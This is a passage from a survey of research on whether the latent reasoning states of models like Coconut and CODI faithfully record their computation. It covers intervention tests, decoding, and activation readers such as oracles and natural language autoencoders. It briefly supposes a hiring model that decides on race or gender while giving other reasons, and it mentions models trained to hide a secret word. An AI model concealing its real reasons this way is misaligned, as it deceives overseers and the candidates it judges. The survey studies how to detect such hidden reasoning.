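The first criterion requires a successful probe, and the second requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe's predictions of the property less certain while leaving other properties roughly as they were. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, if the property is whether a subject is singular, the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" should move closer together. A shift from "is" to "was" would suggest the intervention had damaged something else.

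Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the state. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing the probes' results for other properties. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. This is a form of state-side counterfactual sensitivity, applied to a case where the model has failed.

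Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a state that marks statements as true or false is enough like a belief. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

- accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer;
- coherence: the readings fit together logically and survive rephrasing;
- uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects;
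- use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. In earlier work, they tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negations. Coherent readings could also track something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe.

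The table applies both sets of standards to a tree ring, a diary and a latent state that seems to hold the 7. Herrmann and Levinstein designed their standards for truth and falsity, so applying them to a number goes slightly beyond their intended use.

| Standard | Tree ring | Diary | Latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, about growth | Yes, if the writer is reliable | Yes, if a probe finds the sum on new problems |
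| Use | No, the tree does no task with it | Only if someone acts on it | Yes, if removing the 7 harms the answer as expected |
| Misrepresentation | No | Yes | Yes, if correcting a wrong sum improves the answer |
| Accuracy | Good where drought limits growth | Depends on the writer | Good if the readings match the correct sums |
| Coherence | Hardly applies | Good if the entries agree | Good if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 give the same reading |
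| Uniformity | Poor across climates | Good, if it is all in one language | Good if one reader works on sums and word problems |

A record doesn't have to meet the standard of use, since a diary that nobody opens is still a record of its writer's life. An unread copy of the 7 might likewise be a record of a step the model carried out elsewhere. But if the copy stopped matching the number the model uses, the model's answers would stay the same, so we shouldn't expect training to correct the copy. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that information which never reaches the rest of a system plays no part in producing or explaining the system's behaviour. A state that the model uses is therefore much safer to rely on as a record of its reasoning.

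Some researchers don't think misrepresentation should be a separate criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein find it redundant for their purposes, because a model that can mark a statement as true can also mark a false statement as true. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure on their own. Both may be right about what makes something a representation, but someone relying on a record still has to know what the record will look like when the model is wrong.

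### Order

Latent states have a fixed order, since the model computes each one from those before it. But the model may have computed a step at an earlier position than the one where a reader first finds it, in a form the reader couldn't detect.

The order matters because a model could reach the answer first and fill in the steps afterwards. If it had memorised that 2 × (3 + 4) is 14, a later state could hold a 7 that came from halving the 14. A reader that reported both numbers without their order would make it look as if the model had computed the 7 first and then doubled it.

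Intervening on the model's internal state can distinguish the two cases. If the model computed the 14 from the 7, replacing the 7 with a 9 should change the answer to 18. If it computed the 7 from the 14, replacing the 14 with an 18 should change the later 7 to a 9. These tests show which number depends on the other, which is better evidence of the order of computation than the layer at which a probe first succeeds.

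Some steps have no order to record. In the problem about crosswords and sudokus, the model could work out the 30 minutes and the 40 minutes in the same layer, and only the total has to come after both. A good record would show that the total depended on the two times without adding an order that wasn't there.

### Completeness

A record can omit the step that decided the outcome even if every step it includes is genuine. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might base its recommendation on race or gender while giving other reasons. Suppose its states show that it compared the candidates' experience, and changing this comparison changes the recommendation. The comparison would pass every test of causal role, but the record would still be incomplete if gender also influenced the outcome.

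To check, a researcher could hold the recorded steps fixed and change the candidate's gender. If the recommendation changes, the record is missing something decisive. If it doesn't, the record is complete with respect to gender but may still be incomplete with respect to race or age. Like ablation, this test can create combinations of states that the model doesn't normally produce.

No record could include every multiplication inside the model, and a useful one doesn't need to. Completeness has to be relative to a list of possible influences and a range of inputs. In the Dallas example, "Texas" was a real intermediate step, but a record containing only that step would omit the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside it. Completeness matters most when an overseer wants to clear a model of suspicion.

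### Fidelity to mistakes

When a model makes a mistake, a faithful record shows the mistake it made. Let $s(x)$ be the correct value of a step on problem $x$, $c(x)$ the value the model computed and used, and $R(h(x))$ what the reader finds in the state. The reading is

$$\text{correct if } R(h(x)) = s(x), \qquad \text{faithful if } R(h(x)) = c(x).$$

When the model gets the step right, $s(x)$ and $c(x)$ are the same, so a test that uses only successful steps can't distinguish a faithful reader from one that computes the correct value itself. For the model that answered "16", the correct value is 7 and the faithful value is 8. The usual test of input-side sensitivity also checks for the correct value, so it has the same limitation. On problems where the model gets the step wrong, the test should check for the model's value instead.

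Probe training can make this worse because researchers normally label activations with correct values, which rewards a probe for returning 7 even when the model computed 8. A linear probe that does the addition itself would hide the model's error, and its high accuracy would then be evidence against using it to measure the model's reasoning.

Nobody can look up $c(x)$, but interventions can provide evidence of it. If the model got 8 and doubled it, writing the correct 7 into the state should change the answer from 16 to 14, as in Harding's test. If the model instead added correctly and made its mistake when doubling, the state would already hold a 7, and writing in a 7 would change nothing. A reader might also get the 8 by halving a 16 that the model had already reached. In that case, replacing the 8 with a 9 shouldn't produce an 18. Researchers have begun to decode latent states from runs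 that end in wrong answers.

An activation can represent the problem incorrectly, but it can't be an inaccurate description of the computation because it is part of that computation. If a model adding 3 + 4 has an activation that encodes 8, that activation represents the sum incorrectly but is a reliable sign that the model added wrongly. A diary can be wrong in both ways, because its writer can make a mistake and then describe it inaccurately.

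### A definition that requires correctness

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes correctness in its definition of faithfulness. The paper introduced Ouro, a family of models trained to run the same layers up to four times. It calls a thinking process faithful if it is "procedurally correct" and "causally coupled to the final answer". The second condition means that changing an intermediate state should change the answer accordingly.

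They don't define "procedurally correct" any further. If it means that every step must be valid, a model that adds 3 and 4 to get 8 can't have a faithful process, even if its states clearly show the error. If it means only that the model followed the procedure attributed to it, a faithful record of bad reasoning is possible, but calling the process "correct" is misleading.

The first reading would make faithfulness useless for finding bad reasoning, which is where people need it most. A developer repairing a model has to find the step that went wrong, and an overseer who suspects bad reasoning has to be able to see it. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging an interpretation by what the model should have done applies here too. It is better to establish what the model did before asking whether it was right.

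Zhu and colleagues tested only the causal condition, and they tested it indirectly because, they said, they could not manipulate the latent reasoning. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model pairs of questions from Quora and asked whether the two meant the same thing. Many of the pairs were ambiguous. The researchers reasoned that if the later loops merely rationalised an answer the model had already reached, the answer would stay the same from loop to loop.

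The answer often changed between loops. Of 1,000 pairs, the second and third loops gave the same answer on 551, and the second and fourth on only 361. A linear probe could predict a loop's answer well from that loop's own layers, but not reliably from the end of the previous loop. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning, a probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance). Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer.

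This is good evidence that Ouro's later loops do more than preserve an early decision, but weak evidence of faithfulness. A model that picked "yes" or "no" at random on every loop would also keep changing its answer, while a model that reasoned perfectly and finished by the second loop would stop changing it. The test doesn't identify any reasoning step, and many of the pairs have no clear right answer to judge a procedure against.

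Zhu and colleagues also argue that text decoded from an intermediate loop is a faithful snapshot of the state, because training scores each loop on its prediction of the next token. This training supports reading the text as the model's provisional answer, but not as the step that led to it. An interchange intervention would be a stronger test, and it doesn't require written steps.

### Are prediction and control enough?

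Someone could accept all these distinctions and still doubt that they matter. An overseer wants to predict what a model will do and be able to stop it. If a state helps with both, asking whether it is really a record may seem pointless.

Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) gives this view some philosophical support. He describes a vending machine that enters a certain internal state when it accepts a US quarter. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. The machine works as before, but now the Panamanian coin is the right one and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. The state's meaning depends on what people use the machine for. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what it means, and he thinks the same about the states of human minds.

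A researcher can agree with Dennett and still use the standards above. Harding specifies the model's task in advance instead of looking for one that is independent of human interpretation, and Herrmann and Levinstein partly judge a representation by how useful it is to the people studying the model. Researchers can test for order, completeness and fidelity to mistakes by changing a state or an input and checking what happens, and none of these standards depends on a deeper fact about meaning.

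An overseer can block a wrong answer using a monitor that predicts only that the answer will be wrong. To repair the model, the developer also has to know whether the addition or the doubling failed.

Two interpretations of a state can also predict equally well on familiar problems but differ on new ones. For the model that trained only on doubling, "the sum" and "half the answer" make identical predictions. On 3 × (3 + 4), the sum is 7 but half the answer is 10.5. Even an overseer who cares only about prediction would therefore have to find out which quantity the state holds before relying on it for that problem.

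## What tests of latent reasoning models have found

Most tests of Coconut and CODI use two kinds of problem. One is school-level arithmetic from GSM8K, or from GSM8K-Aug, which has many more training problems. The other is logic puzzles with invented words, from PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle might state that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, mix these facts with many irrelevant ones, and ask which of two categories Tom belongs to. It matters which kind of problem a study used, because a model's latent states can be useless on the puzzles and important for the arithmetic.

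### Removing the latent states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how much latent reasoning a model needs by stopping it early. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six latent states. They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five states and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six.

On the logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models almost always gave the same answer with no latent states. On average, their answer settled within the first 4% of the latent reasoning, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps. On arithmetic, the answer settled after 22.5% to 69% of the latent states, compared with 91% to 99% of the written steps.

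*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports the effect on accuracy for models based on GPT-2 Small. One, a control, uses learned filler tokens instead of latent states, so it has the extra positions but never feeds a vector back to itself.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, states removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, states removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
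| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's fall to 7.7% when its latent states were removed probably exaggerates what those states contribute. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 model trained to answer directly solved 16.8% of the arithmetic problems, so Coconut without its states did worse than a model that never had any. Coconut may have come to depend on having something in those positions, whatever the content. A Coconut variant whose training mixed in other stages throughout did better without its latent states (39.1%) than with them (30.8%), perhaps because it went back to writing out its steps.

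The logic results don't rule out that the latent states hold a spare copy of the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tested this by running each model on a different problem and copying in activations from its run on the original problem. On ProsQA, copying the activations at the prompt's positions largely restored the original output. Copying the latent states restored none of it, though a spare copy would probably have had some effect. On arithmetic, copying all the latent states together restored the output best in both Coconut and CODI.

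Single latent states matter less than the whole set. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent state at a time to zero. This changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models on GSM8K. It mostly changed fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The state that mattered most was often in the middle of the sequence. Coconut models usually depended on single states more than CODI models did, and models built on stronger base models depended less on single states.

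Li and colleagues also recorded, for each problem, the first latent state after which a model could give the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, the models solved most of the solvable questions within the first few states, but on GSM8K the total number solved often kept rising up to the sixth. This total can't fall, because a problem still counts as solved even if the model would get it wrong after the next state, so it overstates how much the later states help.

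### What the written solutions contribute

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 Small scored 98.0% on ProsQA as a Coconut model and 76.0% when trained to answer directly. Only the Coconut model had learned from written solutions, so the gap may not be a benefit of latent reasoning.

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues provide a fairer baseline in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* They trained a single model to answer directly, with written steps, or with latent states, depending on a marker after the question, so all three modes benefit from the same training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this method to the logic puzzles, the advantage of using latent states almost disappeared. Coconut scored the same with latent states as without them, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

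The advantage on arithmetic shrank too. Shen and colleagues had reported that CODI beat a separately trained direct model by 24.7 points. With the shared baseline, a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B showed a gain of 4.9 points in Cywinski and colleagues' tests but a loss of 2.4 points in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found a gain of 5.9 points for a CODI model based on GPT-2.

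These figures may be too low, because training a model in three modes at once seems to weaken its latent reasoning. GPT-2 Coconut solved 33.1% of the arithmetic problems when latent reasoning was its only mode and 22.1% when it was one of three. A model trained to answer directly also has less need to rely on its latent states.

### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning steps only in the arithmetic models, because the logic puzzles didn't require latent states. They projected each latent state onto the vocabulary and kept the top ten tokens. A search program then looked for a known correct solution in these tokens, working backwards from the answer and requiring each step's input numbers to appear before its result.

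In the earlier problem about crosswords and sudokus, the solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The projections give seven lists of tokens, because the position just before the first latent state also has one. The search runs as follows:

1. The model answered 70, which also tops the seventh list, so the search needs an earlier 30 and 40.
2. It finds 40 at the top of the fifth list and 30 at the top of the second.
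3. For 40 it needs an earlier 5 and 8, which are second and third on the fourth list.
4. For 30 it needs an earlier 3 and 10, which are second and third on the first list.

All the numbers are present in a possible order, so the search counts the solution as found. It doesn't check for multiplication and addition signs, which rarely appear in these states.

When the models answered correctly, the search found at least one known solution in 65% to 93% of cases. As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one in 2% to 8% of cases. When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases.

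The range of 65% to 93% depends on a generous rule that lets the search take a step's inputs from the question instead of from the latent states. Without that rule, the GPT-2 Coconut model still reached 65%, but the other three models fell to between 8% and 17%. Their states mostly showed results such as 30 and 40 without the numbers that produced them.

The baseline is also limited because it uses solutions to other problems, which contain different numbers. It mainly shows that the lists aren't so broad that any solution would match. A harder baseline would use wrong solutions built from numbers in the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 3 × 5 = 15.

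But the search misses some valid reasoning. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The known solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model's states showed 36, 46 and the total of 122, but not 76, so the model may have added all three numbers in one step.

For some wrong answers, the mistake was readable in the model's internal states. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The GPT-2 Coconut model answered 140 instead of 60. Its states showed the correct total allowance, 40, and then 140, with 60 ranked much lower at the position where the answer begins. The model seems to have added the allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting it.

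### The same patterns in models without latent reasoning

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests whether such findings are specific to latent reasoning. For arithmetic, the researchers counted how often a state's projection matched an intermediate result from the written solution. The model with filler tokens, which never feeds a vector back, had more matches than CODI. Removing its fillers lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, while the corresponding drop for CODI was 16, so having more decodable content did not mean that a model depended on it more.

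Hao and colleagues had suggested that Coconut explores several paths at once on the logic puzzles, because its early latent states give some probability to several categories and later ones concentrate on those that lead to the answer. The filler-token model showed the same pattern without feeding its vectors back. A Coconut variant that did feed them back, but was trained on a different schedule, showed the reverse.

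These controls show that decoded patterns don't prove a model reasons by feeding vectors back. They don't rule out that CODI uses the values it holds, since a model with filler tokens could also compute intermediate values and use some of them.

The states also match the reasoning steps only loosely. In every model tested, the chance that a state held the step with the same number, such as the third state holding the third step, fell sharply for later steps. Li and colleagues zeroed one state and measured how the prediction changed at each later one. In written reasoning, most of the influence passed from one step to the next, but in latent reasoning much of it skipped intermediate states. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early state to the last. Reading the states from left to right may therefore give a wrong picture of which states depend on which.

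CODI's last reasoning step may not be in its latent states. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested CODI on chains of calculations with only one valid route. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary of the results, CODI's states held the intermediate values in short chains but lacked the middle ones in longer chains, and the model did the final step when it produced the answer. Cywinski and colleagues also didn't find the final answer in CODI's states, and they attribute this to its training examples, which leave out the last written step.

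Different readout methods can also give different results for when a model settles on an answer. Li and colleagues sampled repeated answers to yes-or-no questions and kept the questions that a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. The probabilities the model gave to each answer indicated that it had settled on one early, but a separate probe found support for both answers until the last latent state.

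### Checking a step by editing the problem

Searching for a known solution only works when the solution is available, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method. It generates possible steps from the decoded numbers and tests each one for input-side sensitivity by changing the question.

In one of the researchers' examples, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all medals given out. The top number in one of the CODI model's states was 17. Two calculations with numbers from the question could produce 17, and the researchers compared them by changing one number at a time.

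| Edit to the question | Prediction if the step is 22 − 5 | Prediction if the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | Top number in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three edits. The method then confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 at a later state and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, which gave a complete solution.

For the GPT-2 Coconut model, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the wrong calculation in the medals example also passed one check. The results cover 460 problems that the researchers selected because their numbers were all different and each took up a single token.

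The method found complete solutions much less often for wrong answers than for correct ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it gets a problem wrong. The method may explain part of the gap, because its candidate steps are all arithmetically correct. If a model added 3 and 4 and got 8, that step would not be among the candidates.

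### Accuracy can rise while answers stop following the question

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, edited ProsQA puzzles, which each offer two answers, so that the originally wrong answer became correct. For example, suppose a puzzle asks whether Tom is a zhorpus or a lempus, and the answer is zhorpus. Changing only the sentence "Every wumpus is a zhorpus" to "Every wumpus is a lempus" makes lempus correct. Such an edit was possible for 405 of the 500 test puzzles, and a program confirmed that each one switched the correct answer.

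If $A$ is the right answer to the original puzzle $x$ and $B$ the right answer to the edited puzzle $x'$, then

$$\text{responsiveness} = P\big(\hat{y}(x') = B \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x) = A\big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. This measures whether the answer changes with the problem. It doesn't look at the latent states, so a high score could come from reasoning elsewhere in the model. A low score means that the model often gets the right answer without following the path that makes it right.

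Jin and colleagues measured responsiveness throughout training. As GPT-2 Coconut went from its 11th to its 20th pass through the training data, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. In the version that scored best on validation data, responsiveness had fallen to 16.6%. Responsiveness was 72.5% for a model that wrote out its steps, 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for a model that answered directly. CODI was hardly ever responsive during training, so its low final score doesn't reflect a decline like Coconut's.

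On 345 of the puzzles, Jin and colleagues also made an edit that left the answer unchanged. Late in training, Coconut got 96.8% of these right, compared with 20.9% when the edit changed the answer, so the edits didn't simply confuse the model. But a model that ignored every edit would show the same gap, so the trained model may just have stopped using the edited facts.

The loss occurred as latent states replaced written steps. Coconut's largest drop came when its third written step was replaced, and it was greatest on three-step puzzles, which then had no written steps left. Delaying this replacement by six passes through the data delayed the drop by the same amount. The drop also appeared in two more training runs with different random seeds.

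Two changes to training avoided some of the loss. In one run, Jin and colleagues trained each latent state to predict the first token of the category that the missing step would have reached. Final responsiveness was 30%, compared with 10% for a standard run on the same schedule, and accuracy was also higher. In another run, they kept mixing in examples with written steps. Responsiveness rose to 53%, but only when the model was allowed to write its later steps.

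This fits a distinction in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), which classes Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised and newer methods such as SIM-CoT as strongly supervised. More supervision of the intermediate states may discourage shortcuts. But Jin and colleagues found an improvement in the model's answers, and they would need to intervene on the newly supervised states to show that those states caused it.

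### How much the states influence those answers

Jin and colleagues also replaced all of Coconut's latent states with random noise of the same length. Early in latent training, this changed 13.9% of the model's answers on ProsQA, but by the end it changed none. This decline coincided with the loss of responsiveness, which suggests the two are related.

The more detailed results weaken that link. By the end of training, noise had a much smaller effect on the model's preference between the two answers, and this effect shrank just as much on puzzles where the model still followed the edit as on puzzles where it had stopped. Following the edit therefore didn't depend on latent states that were sensitive to noise.

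Swapping latent states between the two versions of a puzzle supports the same conclusion. When researchers gave the model the original puzzle with the latent states from the edited one, or the reverse, only 2 of 2,430 answers changed. Two thirds of these tests used versions of the model from around the time of the largest drop, including one that still followed most of the edits. The model could still read the correct facts from the question, and it still wrote out some of its steps, so it had other ways to reach its answer.

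Tests that replace a model's latent states can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the replacement used. In the Llama version of CODI, replacing the latent states with their means changed 0.4% of answers on ProsQA, replacing them with noise changed 1.4%, and replacing them with zeros changed 36.9%. The results for means and noise suggest that the model makes little use of what is in the states, although the result for zeros, taken alone, would make the states look necessary.

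Li and colleagues compared six replacements in a Llama-based CODI model on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and found that the choice made little difference to which states mattered most. This and the earlier finding that the choice of replacement matters can both be true, because the overall number of changed answers did vary between replacements, and Li and colleagues replaced only one state at a time.

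### Giving a model another problem's states

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They swapped latent states between questions and compared the effect with that of swapping written chains of thought.

| Model | Accuracy, written steps swapped | Accuracy, latent states swapped | Answers changed (written) | Answers changed (latent) |
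|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent states act as placeholders. That fairly describes how these models behaved on MMLU, but they had learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent states are hardly ever needed. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge. The models therefore had little need to learn to store useful information in their latent states during training, or to use it on the test.

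Swapping latent states can change most of a model's answers on arithmetic. Jin and colleagues trained two GPT-2 Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems, one to write the number and the other to choose between two options. Swapping in latent states from another question changed 88.7% of the first model's answers early in training and 93.2% at the end. For the second model, the share of changed answers fell from 33.3% to 11.3%. When the states were replaced with noise, the share also rose during training for the first model and fell for the second.

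The levels aren't directly comparable, because a slight disturbance can turn one number into another, while a model with two options has only one other answer to give. This doesn't easily explain the opposite trends, though. With two options, the model may learn to recognise a plausible answer without calculating it. It also did better than a model with written steps in this format (86.8% against 82.8%), but worse when it had to write the number (35.6% against 44.6%). Its better result with two options is therefore not evidence that the latent states carried out the reasoning.

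*CALR* (2026) tests other designs for whether they depend on having latent states at all and whether they depend on what those states contain. One model with continuous latent states needed the states to be present but was insensitive to their problem-specific content. Another model, which used a fixed set of codes, stayed near its usual accuracy of 53% when the researchers swapped, randomised or deleted the codes. Its accuracy fell to 1% when they hid the question from the part of the model that produces the answer.

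### A study that calls the states faithful

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude that latent states are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". They trained Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most of their argument for calling the states faithful concerns what can be decoded from them.

They averaged the latent states matched to each written step and trained a linear map to predict the model's activation at the end of that step from the average. The map's output had a cosine similarity to the real activation 0.61 higher than the unmapped latent state did (vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1). However, activations at the ends of steps may be similar across problems, in which case a map that learned only their average could do well. The activation from another problem would therefore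 be a better baseline. Projecting the averaged states onto the vocabulary also gave the right top token 38% of the time.

Chang and colleagues' interventions support a much weaker claim. Removing all the latent states changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with states from another problem changed 2.5%, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues still describe the latent result as a transfer of the other problem's "plan", because 48.3% of the latent transplants shifted the model in the direction of the other problem's answer, against 30% of the written ones. But a shift unrelated to the other problem might go in that direction about half the time.

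Moving one early state in the direction that made the correct answer more likely had more effect, changing 24.1% of answers. But the researchers chose that direction for its effect on the answer, not for any link to an intermediate value, so this isn't evidence that the state records a step.

### Writing a chosen value into CODI

Cywinski and colleagues provide the best evidence that a latent state can hold a particular step. They gave a Llama-based CODI model problems from 20 templates, each needing three steps. In one example, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2. The three steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

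Using the logit lens, researchers found the 8 in the third latent state and the 16 in the fifth. Intermediate values were also easy to read in problems the model got wrong. The researchers then replaced each of these two states with an average from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but it fell notably when they had different ones. Neither replacement had an effect at the other positions.

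They also tested whether replacing a state would produce a specific new answer. If the fifth state holds the 16 and they replace it with a state for 20, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28 instead of 24. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did without a replacement or with a random vector. This is state-side counterfactual sensitivity, although the model often kept its original answer. The question still implied 24, and the model could partly work out the result from the question alone.

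To limit that second route, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging its activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent states raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent states taken from other problems worked equally well if those problems had the same intermediate values, but didn't help otherwise. So the intermediate values were enough for some correct answers, but the model usually needed the question as well.

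### How far the conflict can be explained

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. On ProsQA, different teams have found that removing, replacing or swapping the latent states usually has little effect, although setting them to zero did affect one CODI model. On open-ended arithmetic, several teams found that the states matter. Zhang and colleagues' negative result and Cywinski and colleagues' positive one hardly conflict, because the tasks were so different.

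Different criteria explain most of the remaining disagreement. Chang and colleagues call latent states faithful largely because they can decode them, while Zhang and colleagues conclude from the small effect of swaps that the states don't encode reasoning, even though the two groups' swap results are similar. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's positive results on arithmetic concern decoding and the response to edited questions, and they intervene on the latent reasoning only by stopping it early. Cywinski and colleagues' value swaps complement those results for CODI, but Coconut has had no equally specific test.

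Results from swapping all the latent states still conflict. The swap changed about 90% of answers in Jin and colleagues' GPT-2 Coconut model on open-ended arithmetic, but only 2.5% in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which also seems to have used GSM8K. Model size may be the reason, since a larger model can do more of a simple problem in a single pass. Li and colleagues found that stronger base models depend less on single states, which fits this explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping experiment fits it too, since the answer settled after 69% of the states in GPT-2 Coconut but after 22.5% in the Llama version. A proper test would run the same swap on models of several sizes with the same training.

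### What small models trained on written solutions cannot show

The arithmetic models learned from solutions like "3 + 5 = 8", so finding an 8 in their latent states isn't surprising. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this training may explain their encouraging results. Cywinski and colleagues expect that a model trained by trial and error, with no written examples to imitate, could develop states that the logit lens can't read.

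Some evidence already supports this concern. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study by Lu and colleagues of the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, which needed no special examples of reasoning for training. Lu and colleagues projected the model's activations onto its vocabulary and found little sign of step-by-step reasoning. The projections also became less meaningful as the number of loops grew.

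The tests also provide little evidence about harder problems. If a model can answer a problem in a single pass, finding that it ignores its latent states doesn't show how it would handle a problem that requires them. The largest models in these studies had 8 billion parameters, and most of the detailed decoding used models with about 1 billion or fewer.

Longer reasoning may be harder to read as well. When allowed to use numbers from the question, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search found a known solution for 99% of the two-step problems that GPT-2 Coconut got right, but for only 38% of the five-step ones. For GPT-2 CODI, the figures were 85% and 20%. None of these experiments tested latent reasoning nearly as long as written reasoning, which often runs to thousands of tokens for one question.

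## Describing a state in English: reconstruction as a criterion

Most readers that researchers have used on Coconut and CODI return a number or a list of tokens. That works for arithmetic, where a step has a short answer, but other steps need a sentence, such as "this user's first language is probably Russian". Some newer readers therefore produce English descriptions, which are harder to check than numbers. With natural language autoencoders, the best-known of these methods, developers judge a description by whether another model can reconstruct the activation from it.

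### Lists of tokens and answers to questions

The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an activation $h$ from an intermediate layer, needs no training. With the model's final rescaling included, its output is the $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

The lens can't add inferences of its own, but it doesn't show how the tokens are related. A list containing "reward" and "even" could come from a model that predicts a reward for even numbers or from one that predicts a reward for avoiding them. In some models, the lens also produces meaningless output until the late layers.

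An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study and receives the activation at a placeholder position in its prompt. The oracle learns from questions with known answers. Some are about instructions the studied model received, some are yes-or-no classifications, and some ask for the text just before or after the activation. In one demonstration, a model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle named both the game and the word.

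An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. If asked what the model calculated inside the brackets of 2 × (3 + 4), an oracle could recover the question and do the addition itself. The adding probe has the same problem, but an oracle is far more capable than that probe.

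The hidden-word game is a partial check. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, had models with a secret word write fixed or uninformative text, which gives few clues to the word. An ordinary oracle still recovered the word well from models trained to give hints, but less well from models trained to refuse.

They also found that training can make an oracle worse at reading what it was trained on. For one group of models, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on activations from a model hiding a different word, and 35% when that model hid the same word. Probes could still decode the word inside the oracle, so the failure arose in how the oracle produced its answer. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

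### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Researchers rarely know what an activation contains, so questions with known answers are in short supply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that doesn't need them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study:

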